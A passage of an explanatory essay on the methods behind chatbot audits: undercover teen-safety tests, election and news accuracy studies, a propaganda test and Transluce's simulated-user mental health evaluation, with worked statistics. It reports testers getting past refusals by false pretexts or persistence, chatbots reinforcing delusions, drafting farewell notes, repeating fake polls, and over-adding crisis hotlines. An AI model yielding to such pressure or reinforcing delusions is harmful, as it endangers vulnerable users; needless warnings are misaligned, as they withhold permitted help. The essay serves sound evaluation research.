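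Other versions are harder to defend. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, would lead a reader to guess that the chatbots had started the planning. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, describes the investigators as "posing as ordinary users". Their user accounts may have looked ordinary, but the investigators spent hours working around refusals, which ordinary users don't do.

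### Worst cases and typical use

Critics of undercover tests object that auditors look for the worst case and then report it as everyday behaviour. Brinsa, who is otherwise sympathetic to CCDH, points out that neither 41% nor 82% measures how often an ordinary teenager gets a bad answer. A headline about safety promises failing "in 41% of ChatGPT responses" encourages readers to think that 41% does.

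CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told Education Week in 2025, "We weren't trying to trick ChatGPT", but his researchers had given false reasons for their questions when it refused to answer. In 2026 CCDH improved its reporting by separating the first answers from those it got by pressing on. Readers who think 20 minutes of coaxing is unrealistic can ignore the 82% figure and look only at the 41% for first answers, which is still worrying.

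What a typical teenager meets depends on two numbers:

share of conversations with a harmful answer = share that raise a dangerous subject × failure rate when they do

Suppose one teenage conversation in 1,000 resembles CCDH's questions, and 41% of those contain a harmful answer. That is about one conversation in 2,400. If teenagers have ten million conversations a day, about 4,100 of them contain a harmful answer. Both would be right if OpenAI said that more than 99.9% of conversations are fine and CCDH said that thousands of children are at risk.

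Undercover testers can estimate only how often an AI system fails when a dangerous subject comes up. Information on how often such subjects come up is in the companies' logs, and the Youth AI Safety Institute has asked OpenAI to share data with independent researchers. Other auditors, such as the research lab Transluce, have tried to get closer to real use by simulating large numbers of users in crisis.

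CCDH responds to the objection by saying, "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." It is right that rare failures matter when one of them might contribute to a child's death. But a standard that allows no failures is nearly useless for an audit, because a patient tester will eventually get a bad answer out of any chatbot, so every product would fail.

Aiming for zero also has drawbacks. The institute's experts judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in 27 cases. A teenager who sees a helpline under every answer may stop noticing it. If every awkward question set off a parental alert, some teenagers would stop asking, including those with nobody else to ask. The institute's 95% threshold is more useful because a product could meet it and critics can argue for a higher or lower one.

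For GAO's question, the worst case is the right one to test, and typical use hardly matters. Almost nobody asks a chatbot to plan a bombing, and the few who are serious will not give up at the first refusal. Children in distress fall somewhere between ordinary users and determined attackers, since some will take the first answer and leave while others will argue for an hour.

### Undercover tests as evidence in court

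In mid-November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. CCDH says *Fake Friend* is helping the state's case. It also says Virginia is using its research against Elon Musk's companies, and Oregon and Virginia have both sued over sexualised images of children made with Grok. Brinsa found a transcript from another undercover test in the bankruptcy proceedings of the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot. In it, a character tells a researcher posing as a 12-year-old that "no one can see us".

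The two allegations against OpenAI need different evidence. A state can show that a company misled parents by comparing what the company promised with what the product did. If the promise was unqualified, a few well-documented failures may be enough, and it matters much less whether they were typical. *Fake Friend* can't show that OpenAI's parental controls didn't work, because CCDH published it in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced them. CCDH's 2026 report and the institute's assessment both test the controls directly.

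Simulated users make it harder to show that ChatGPT endangered children, because no child was in the conversation. The state would want evidence of what real children asked and how ChatGPT answered, and only OpenAI has the full record. An undercover test can still help by giving a court reason to order OpenAI to hand over relevant conversations.

OpenAI's lawyers will probably examine the test just as closely. CCDH has said that full transcripts are in its reports or available from its researchers, which will help it defend the test. The 53% figure looks easiest to challenge, since it came from an interface that teenagers don't use. Testers who lie about their age may also face questions about their own conduct, and private groups have little of the legal protection that a government office has.

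## Tests of chatbots on voting and news

A voter registration deadline is a matter of public record, whereas CCDH and the Youth AI Safety Institute had to judge whether an answer could harm a child, which reasonable people can disagree about. To test a chatbot on facts like this deadline, an auditor first writes an answer key, usually from official websites, and then compares each reply with it. Auditors who work this way can still report very different failure rates for similar products, because they ask different questions and define errors differently.

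For *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, an early test by Proof News, a panel of experts rated several AI models' answers about US elections. A majority of the panel judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

### The 2026 midterm study

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US non-profit, commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to monitor what chatbots told voters before the midterm elections of November 2026. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results) and AI Mode (a chat version of search). They covered 63 House, Senate and governor's races that election forecasters had rated as close in July. A wrong answer is most likely to affect the outcome in a close race, but close races also get the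 most news coverage, so chatbots may do worse on other races.

Gardner (2026) explains in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete, the list of popular searches that appears as someone types. The questions covered voting rules, likely winners, and candidates' policies, backgrounds and controversies. This method stops an auditor from inventing questions that a chatbot is likely to get wrong. But people often tell a chatbot much more about their situation than they type into a search box, so popular searches may not be typical of what people ask chatbots.

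The researchers also wrote some questions for ten races based on opponents' attacks on candidates. These questions covered only attacks on Democrats, so the results can't show whether chatbots treat the two parties equally.

By 20 October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers over 85 days. Each product gave an average of about four answers per race per day, so many of the questions must have been repeats. Repeating a question each day is a good way to catch a chatbot that has missed a rule change, but it adds little variety.

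In an October sample of answers to questions about how to vote, IFPG reported that 13.9% contained at least one outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The difference matters because some errors are fairly safe. A voter who is told that registration closes a week earlier than it does will probably just register early. Claude made a more dangerous mistake for Michigan's 4th congressional district, where it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

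IFPG published these figures eight days before the election and promised to publish the full methodology afterwards, with its final report. Voters therefore got the warning before the election, but had less information for judging how reliable it was.

### Seven products and one average

On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in about one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The published average for all seven products was 13.9%, less than half of Claude's rate. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the seven rates add up to about 97 percentage points. Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT account for 68 of those, so the other four products averaged about 7%, roughly half the published average.

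It also gives every product equal weight, although voters don't use them equally. In Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, a company that tracks conversations with chatbots reports that 70% to 85% of the people asking about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT gets 80% of voters' questions and the other six products share the rest equally. The average failure rate would then be:

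(0.80 × 10%) + (0.20 × 14.6%) = 10.9%

Here 14.6% is the average for the other six products. The true figure could be lower still, since many people see AI Overviews without opening a chatbot, and Evertune's conversations probably don't include those views.

The products' ranking can also change with the subject. On 20 October, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up its survey results. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that IFPG found 869 answers in its collection that quoted the made-up results. Copilot accounted for 298, ChatGPT for 258, Claude for 147 and Gemini for 13. ChatGPT repeated the fake polls more often than Claude, although it did much better on voting rules.

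The fake polls also show that an answer key can be wrong. The chatbots had mostly taken Wedgewood's numbers from websites that collect polls, and *The New York Times* had included the same numbers in its collection. A careful grader who checked answers against those sources in September would have marked the fake numbers correct.

### The companies' replies

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US public broadcaster NPR, Anthropic's spokesperson objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them comparable.

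The objection is plausible. Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its replies to people who ask for voting advice. It had also announced a partnership to bring official voting information into conversations there. A test through the API could miss both. Wang and colleagues had found that API and app results often differ, though the API scores in their study were slightly better on average.

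IFPG made the right check, but it was internal, and "comparable" is vague. If Claude were wrong 33% of the time through the API and 25% on the web, some people would call those rates comparable, and Anthropic would have a fair complaint. Publishing both rates for the same questions would show how much they differ.

Other evidence suggests that the API does not fully explain the errors. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a *Washington Post* investigation, Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported that Claude named the wrong congressional district for more than one in five addresses. They seem to have used the consumer products, since they describe the links that ChatGPT and Claude show beneath their answers.

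Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. NPR also ran a smaller test itself, in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, with the reporters often claiming to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates. OpenAI complained that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT", apparently about this test rather than the larger one.

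Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of Claude's US conversations in one week of September. That figure doesn't measure how often people ask Claude about deadlines. Meta pointed to its spending on safety, and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not respond. IFPG had not tested either company's chatbot.

### News answers in 14 languages

In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much wider test of answers about the news, with the BBC leading the work. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources, such as a claim credited to the wrong outlet, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies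 affected 20%.

Journalists are well placed to notice when a chatbot misreports their own stories. They also have a stake in the results, because chatbots compete with their employers for readers. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* notes that the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce the law on chatbots. A second group of graders from outside the news business would make the 45% figure more convincing.

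Here, too, one product raises the average. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. If the four products supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The BBC had run its own test a few months earlier, so there is some evidence of change. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant problems on BBC questions fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU warns against comparing the earlier 51% with the new overall figure of 45%, which comes from a different set of questions and graders.

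The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the study on a rolling basis but doesn't seem to have published a repeat in 2026. Çıtak (2026) describes "new research" in an April 2026 article, but the results are from the 2025 study. Those results show how four products performed in 2025, and companies have since replaced the models behind them.

### What counts as wrong

One news story on the study had the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The article gives the correct figures, but most readers would take "an error" in the headline to mean a false statement, while the rate for major inaccuracies was 20%. A stricter standard that counted minor problems would have raised the overall figure from 45% to 81%.

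de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, give a detailed account of how they graded answers about voting. They tested six models on 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, which the researchers had checked with election officials. The other five pushed a false or disputed claim.

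For each ordinary question, they wrote down everything a voter would need to know, including deadlines, exceptions and any expected changes to the law. An AI model compared the chatbots' answers with this key and flagged possible faults. Seven analysts then graded each answer as complete and accurate, incomplete or unclear, outdated, or inaccurate. Analysts graded a sample of 300 answers a second time to check for consistency.

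In English, 16% of answers were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. (Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for the election.) The researchers give the total as 29%, but say only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of all answers, could meaningfully mislead a voter. This doesn't quite match their own grading rule, which defines an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter who follows it with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Under that definition, any of the 29% could lead to a lost vote.

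An answer can also contain no errors but be of little use to a voter because it leaves out candidates. According to CyberScoop, the advocacy group States United retested two models in three states in 2026 and found that their error rates had dropped to zero, which the group called "real progress". But ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. That percentage could come from as few as nine answers, so it may not be very reliable.

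An audit's error rate depends on how it counts refusals and missing answers. Schaul and Duncan asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county and collected more than 3,000. In 48% of the guides, the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in. When it did, it was wrong 22% of the time. So out of every 100 guides, about 41 named the right district, 11 named the wrong one and 48 named none.

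ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually gave no district. Ranking products by wrong answers alone would favour chatbots that don't answer. But a voter given no district can look it up, and may not notice if the district given is wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that chatbots got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent", which counts every missing district as a wrong one.

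The largest effect comes from combining several standards and failing an answer that misses any one of them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Suppose 60% of answers failed on bias and 60% on sources, and the three kinds of failure were unrelated. The share that failed on at least one would be:

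1 − (0.64 × 0.40 × 0.40) = 90%

Under this rule, an accurate answer that cites a weak source counts as a failure. One of Forum AI's experts wrote in the newsletter Anchor Change that people were asking chatbots to check facts and that the tools were "getting it wrong nearly every time", a claim the 36% figure doesn't support.

Each of these five tests produced at least two failure rates that someone could put in a headline:

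| Test | Broader rule | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Voting questions (Gardner) | 13.9% had an outdated or inaccurate fact | 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Voting questions in English (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 29% were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 12% were outdated or inaccurate |
| House districts (Schaul and Duncan) | 59% named no district or the wrong one | 11% named the wrong one |
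| News questions (EBU) | 45% had a significant problem of any kind | 20% had a major inaccuracy |
| Election questions (Bloomberg Government) | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% had a factual error |

The narrower figures are more useful to a voter deciding whether to trust a chatbot about a deadline. The broader ones matter for judging whether a chatbot can replace a newspaper, because readers need to know where a claim came from.

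### Question choice and sample size

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 100 questions and finds 14 errors. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true failure rate. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

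[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the failure rate in the test, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 14 errors in 100 answers, the interval runs from about 8.5% to 22%. With 140 errors in 1,000 answers, the same failure rate, it runs from about 12% to 16%. Ten times as many answers make the interval about a third as wide, because its width shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of n.

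IFPG's press release omits the number of answers in the October sample, so readers can't calculate an interval for the 13.9%. The formula also assumes that each answer is a separate piece of evidence, so it understates the true uncertainty for IFPG's daily repeats and for the repeated prompts in CCDH's *Fake Friend*.

Neither interval corrects for unrepresentative questions. Suppose 80% of voters' questions are easy and a chatbot gets 5% of them wrong, while the other 20% are hard and it gets half of them wrong. Its true failure rate is (0.80 × 5%) + (0.20 × 50%), or 14%. An auditor who thinks the hard questions are more important makes them half of the test and should expect a failure rate of 27.5%. With 1,000 questions, the interval would be about 25% to 30%, which doesn't include the true rate. Asking 10,000 questions in the same proportions would narrow the interval, but it would still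 be centered near 27.5%.

De la Fuente and colleagues knew their questions were harder than average. They picked their ten states partly because those states had recently changed election rules, had lawsuits under way or had a history of controversy. They warn readers not to treat the results as a national estimate. This is a sensible way to look for problems, as long as anyone who quotes the number includes the warning.

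The *Post*'s sample, with addresses in every county, is broader but still doesn't match the electorate. If every county is weighted equally, a rural Texas county with a few hundred people affects the result as much as Los Angeles County, with ten million. Large urban counties contain several congressional districts, while many rural ones lie within one, so a sample that followed the population might have turned up more answers naming the wrong district.

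Chatbots also did worse in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of answers to the ordinary questions were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. IFPG found that chatbots refused to answer, returned an error or gave no response for 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English. Testing only in English would overstate how well these products serve Spanish speakers, and averaging the two languages would hide the difference.

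### A favourable result

In August 2026 NPR reported that chatbots had handled foreign propaganda better than it expected. Researchers had worried that foreign governments could fill the web with false stories for chatbots to repeat. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the story was true, and the other assumed that it was.

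One story, for example, blamed Ukraine for shelling a historic monastery that Russia had hit. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NewsGuard's staff typed the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude by hand in mid-July. NPR then checked whether each reply began by giving the right answer or challenging the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the correct conclusion. NPR rated a reply that did all three a debunk, one that did none a complete failure, and any other reply muddled.

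The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Under the strict scoring rule, a reply that repeated a false story for five paragraphs and raised doubts in the sixth did not count as a success.

About a quarter of the replies were therefore muddled or wrong. Another newsroom might have led with that, but NPR had good reason not to, since chatbots left the false story unchallenged less often than search engines did. NPR had typed the questions into four search engines, and counted a search as failed if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than ordinary links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the false story most of the time. None of the election tests included a comparison like this, so their readers can't tell whether voters would make fewer mistakes by using a search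 engine instead of a chatbot.

The 180 chatbot replies concern only 15 stories, and a different 15 might have changed the average noticeably. If a single chatbot debunked the falsehood in three quarters of its 30 replies, the confidence interval would run from about 57% to 87%, which is too wide to rank the chatbots usefully. NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story. Research that NPR cites suggests that chatbots do worse when reliable sources are scarce, so they would probably have more trouble with a falsehood that nobody had investigated.

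Google objected to the method even though its products did well. It said many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and the questions were "rare" and not typical of normal use. Few people probably ask such questions, but NPR was testing whether propaganda gets into the answers when they do. Google also said it had already updated some of the answers, and the failed searches that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary. Amazon similarly stopped Alexa from making voter guides after the *Post*'s test. In both tests, the companies first fixed the cases the reporters had shown them.

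NewsGuard's earlier figures were much worse. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in NewsGuard's regular monitoring in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. That monitoring and the newer test used different stories, so the difference doesn't prove that chatbots improved. But de la Fuente and colleagues found that all six of their models usually rejected false claims about elections in English, and that none endorsed them more than 4% of the time.

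Readers need to see the favourable results to interpret the bad ones. Suppose ten newsrooms each ask the same chatbot 100 questions, and its true failure rate is 14%. By chance, the worst of the ten results will be about 19% on average. If only that newsroom publishes, because the other nine decide they have no story, readers will see a well-run test that overstates the problem by more than a third.

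## Transluce's mental health evaluation

On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, published an evaluation of how AI models respond to users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) or mania (a period of extreme energy and poor judgement). OpenAI and Anthropic told Transluce how their users talk about mental health, whereas CCDH and the Youth AI Safety Institute had to guess how teenagers in distress talk to ChatGPT, because only OpenAI can read the real conversations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce privileged access so that it could compare their chatbot apps with their APIs.

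### Why mental health, and which models

Chatbots had already been linked to several deaths. Transluce's July 2026 essay, *Toward a public science of model behavior*, describes a man for whom a chatbot turned the children's book *Goodnight Moon* into a "suicide lullaby" in the weeks before he killed himself. OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over suicides that followed conversations with AI systems, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Many of the people at risk are young, and nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*.

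Transluce wanted a repeatable measurement rather than a collection of bad examples because, the essay argues, AI developers make progress on whatever they can measure. Its example is ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures from 2009 that let researchers compare image classifiers fairly. A score for behaviour in a crisis could give developers a similar target, but a company could also train its model to do well on the test without making it safer for real users.

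Transluce tested 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some variants may be different configurations of the same model, so there are probably fewer than 77 separate models. The period starts with the release of GPT-4o, one of the older models that Transluce links to cases of suicide and psychosis, so readers can compare the models people were using when those cases occurred with the ones that replaced them.

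### The simulated users

The 157 simulated users, each a written persona, held more than 50,000 conversations with the 77 variants. These conversations contained over a million messages, or about 20 each. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each variant had about 650, roughly four with each user.

Transluce's test is very large for the field. By comparison, SIM-VAIL is an automated audit that researchers from several universities, Microsoft and the UK AI Security Institute published in *Nature Medicine*. It used 30 user profiles and 810 conversations with nine chatbots, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. That is three conversations for each pairing of profile and chatbot.

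Sending the same users to every model makes comparisons much fairer. If one chatbot got mostly mild cases and another mostly severe ones, their failure rates would be hard to compare. Real users never have the same conversation twice, so nobody could run this comparison on real traffic.

As with CCDH's repeated prompts, four conversations with one simulated user provide less evidence than four with different users. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

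effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of conversations, m is the number with each user, and ρ measures how similar the results are for the same user, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose 50 of the users had delusions or mania, and each talked to a model four times. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 conversations provide as much information as 80 unrelated ones. A measured failure rate of 36% would then have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points instead of 7. A 30-point gap between two models would still be convincing, unlike a five-point gap.

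### What the companies' data added

Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns rather than the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real people. Axios (2026) gave the scan period as a week in its newsletter, but only as "a set timeframe" in its website article the same day.

A one-week scan may be long enough. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so even rare kinds of crisis should turn up many times. A bigger worry is that if the companies' software looks for signs of distress, it will miss people who hide their distress well, and the patterns will mostly come from obvious cases.

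Like Lighthouse Reports in Amsterdam, Transluce received only a summary of the records. It could check whether the patterns looked plausible, but no one can tell from patterns alone which conversations a company left out.

The data also made the simulated users talk more realistically, but the mix of users wasn't typical because Transluce designed many of the 157 as difficult edge cases. If a model reinforces delusions in 36% of these conversations, the rate among real users with delusions could be much lower, or it could be higher if the patterns missed the hardest cases.

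Other researchers have found ways to add realism without a company's help. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, for a benchmark from the company Mpathic. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took real transcripts from people who reported psychological harm and tested how models would respond to their messages, given the earlier conversation. This avoids inventing a user. But the people in the transcripts had already come to harm, and they can't react to a new model's reply, whereas a simulated user can calm down or push harder.

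### Clinicians, human checks and judge models

Transluce scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, helping someone prepare for death or connecting a user with human support. More than 30 clinical experts, including people from the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Crisis Text Line, helped define and validate the behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the evaluation, are more exploratory.

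Transluce used judge models to score the conversations because a million messages were too many for a team of clinicians to read, and it published more than a million of the judges' results. Scoring 50,000 conversations once for each of 14 behaviours would produce only 700,000 results, so the judges seem to have scored some conversations more than once or against additional criteria.

Clinicians can agree on an excellent definition that a judge model then applies badly. To check the judges and the simulated users, Transluce used human labelling, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data on real use. Human labels are useful because they reveal two kinds of error, the real cases a judge misses and the harmless conversations it flags. The failure rate that readers see depends on both:

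measured rate = (true rate × share of real cases caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless conversations flagged)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations. A model that never reinforced a delusion would have a measured rate of 2%, and one that reinforced delusions in 80% of conversations would have a rate of about 72%. This judge can easily tell a very bad model from a good one, but it can't rank two good models whose measured rates are 2% and 4%. The error rates may also differ between behaviours, since explicit encouragement of suicide is probably easier to recognise than a short story that is really about its author.

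### Much better in an obvious crisis

Through the API, Transluce found almost no instances of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. They also connected users with human support more often than older models did. Rates for reinforcing delusions and mania fell sharply:

| Models | Conversations in which they reinforced delusions or mania |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 69% to 82% |
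| The newest models | about 2% to 36% |

Even the worst of the newest models did this about half as often as the best of the three older ones. That gap is too large for chance or a slightly unreliable judge to explain. SIM-VAIL supports the finding. Its researchers, quoted in epachesky's *How do we understand when AI chatbots fail*, found concerning behaviour in most of the chatbots, "albeit reduced in newer models".

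The range among the newest models, from 2% to 36%, is just as important for someone choosing a chatbot. The announcement doesn't name the model at either end, but refers readers to a table in the full report with rates for each behaviour and model.

Some later results are less encouraging. In October, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported on research showing that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. This is consistent with Transluce's findings, because referrals can become more common and still be too rare. The Youth AI Safety Institute's low count of crisis hotlines also suggests that referrals are too rare.

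The improvement may not extend to other illnesses either. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes research that found chatbots had improved at handling suicidal thoughts but still struggled with most other conditions. When OpenAI introduced its own benchmark in September, it argued that most evaluations concentrate on emergencies and leave out ordinary conversations about mental health. OpenAI has an interest in being judged on a broader test, but it is right that a model can do well in an emergency and still give poor advice about everyday stress.

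### Suicide as a writing task

Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details in the conversation suggested the user was writing about themselves. They occasionally helped with preparations for death, such as farewell notes to family.

People disagree about whether this creative writing is a failure. Novelists write about suicide, and some people write about despair to cope with it. A model that refused every such request would be useless to the novelist and might end a lonely person's only conversation. But the "suicide lullaby" was also creative writing, and its reader died. The disagreement is mostly about whether a model can tell these users apart. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that "models aren't great at detecting that". In Mpathic's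 test, too, models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

The evidence that such writing causes harm is also weaker than the evidence for the clinically validated behaviours, because Transluce identified this behaviour during the evaluation and treats it as a gray area. Transluce therefore lacked some of the protection that the Youth AI Safety Institute got by setting its standard in advance, but it found a problem that a fixed list would have missed. It could now test the same definition on a new set of users.

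Helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same reply. A model might urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note they had requested. Older models were more likely to produce the harmful text without such advice, so these mixed replies are an improvement, but they make a single pass mark misleading. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which counted crisis resources, would pass such a reply if it named a hotline, while CCDH would probably have called it harmful. Scoring each behaviour separately lets an auditor record both.

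### Whether the apps are safer

Companies often object, as Anthropic did after the midterm study, that tests through the API miss some of the app's safeguards. Three companies gave Transluce privileged access to study the differences. Transluce reported in its announcement that models "are not generally safer" in the consumer app than through the API, apart from resource banners, which are notices that show users where to find help.

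This weakens the companies' objection considerably, at least for conversations about mental health. An auditor who can test only the API will miss the banners, but shouldn't assume that the app's replies are better. Individual products can still differ from this general finding. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, found about half as much bad behaviour from ChatGPT-4o in the app as through the API.

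The ChatGPT-4o result matters for Transluce's comparison of older and newer models. By 2026 the older models were available only through the API, so Transluce could not test them in the apps, where most people had used them, and it warns that they may have behaved differently there. If GPT-4o reinforced delusions half as often in the app as through the API, its rate there would have been 35–41%, close to that of the worst of the newest models. Users may therefore have experienced a smaller improvement than the drop from GPT-4o's API rate of 69–82% suggests. There was probably still some improvement, since some of the newest models are near 2%.

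### From the announcement to the transcripts

Transluce's announcement summarises a few findings for a subset of the models, and its interactive report has the full results, methods and examples. A public dataset called SimMH-Chat contains the transcripts, the judges' results, the personas and the scoring rules. Another, MHUsage, describes how real people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, in a form meant to protect their privacy.

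A reader who doubts a figure in the report's table can check it against a count of the judges' results for that model in SimMH-Chat. The reader can then read a random sample of the conversations, including some that the judges did not flag. If a clinician read 100 flagged conversations and thought 10 were harmless, between 6% and 17% of the judge's flags for that behaviour would probably be false alarms. Few of the other audits allow this much checking. ProPublica's did, and an outsider found a mistake in its data three years later.

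Readers can also use the transcripts to check the news coverage. Axios reported that most models were too willing to help with creative writing about suicide, farewell notes and similar tasks. Transluce's announcement supports the claim about creative writing, but calls help with preparing for death, including farewell notes, "the few remaining instances". Someone who read only the news story would think that most chatbots readily write suicide notes.

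The newsletter and the article also describe users' distress differently. According to the newsletter, models helped even when a user's distress "was apparent", while according to the article, they helped when it "should have been apparent". A model that detects distress but doesn't act on it needs a different fix from one that fails to detect it. Schwettmann's remark about detection fits the article's wording better.

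Readers can't check the material that came from inside the companies. MHUsage describes real conversations, and nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can compare it with the originals. Repeating the comparison of apps and APIs under the same conditions would require the same access.

### Cooperation and dependence

Transluce fails Birhane and colleagues' strict test for an external auditor of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because it signed legal agreements with all three companies. It published a template of the agreements and a detailed disclosure of the conditions it worked under. Readers can use these to investigate the points Bogen recommends, such as whether a company controlled the questions or the publication of findings. The disclosure follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

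Transluce is also linked to AI companies through donations from their employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that Anthropic employees donated 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees donated 6%, and that no company has paid it for an evaluation. An auditor may also soften its findings to keep its access, and Transluce has since agreed to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI, according to its post *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

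The published results don't look like a favour to the companies that helped. The three older models that Transluce named for reinforcing delusions came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the finding about apps removes an excuse all three could have used. But the announcement opens with the improvement, and the companies were noticeably friendlier than OpenAI had been to CCDH. OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress", Anthropic praised reports like it for "important insights", and Google said Gemini continued to improve. They may have thought the method fairer, or just liked the result more. Favourable scores are useful to a company, and epachesky mentions a wellness app that cited its top score on another mental health test as a sign of its safety.

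The cooperation was also uneven. The patterns came from users of ChatGPT and Claude, but Transluce tested models from six other developers with the same simulated users. People may talk differently to Meta's or DeepSeek's chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic knew how their own users talk before the test began, and may have trained their models on similar conversations. That would benefit their users, but it could make their models look better than a rival's for reasons that don't apply to the rival's users.

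The data was probably still worth the entanglement, because Transluce published enough for others to challenge its scoring without trusting it. But publishing the 157 personas makes them less useful for future tests, since any developer can now train on them. Transluce plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026 and to adapt its approach to other subjects, possibly including eating disorders and political persuasion. Other auditors could use those tools to create new personas and test whether a model that does well with the published ones also does well with the new ones.

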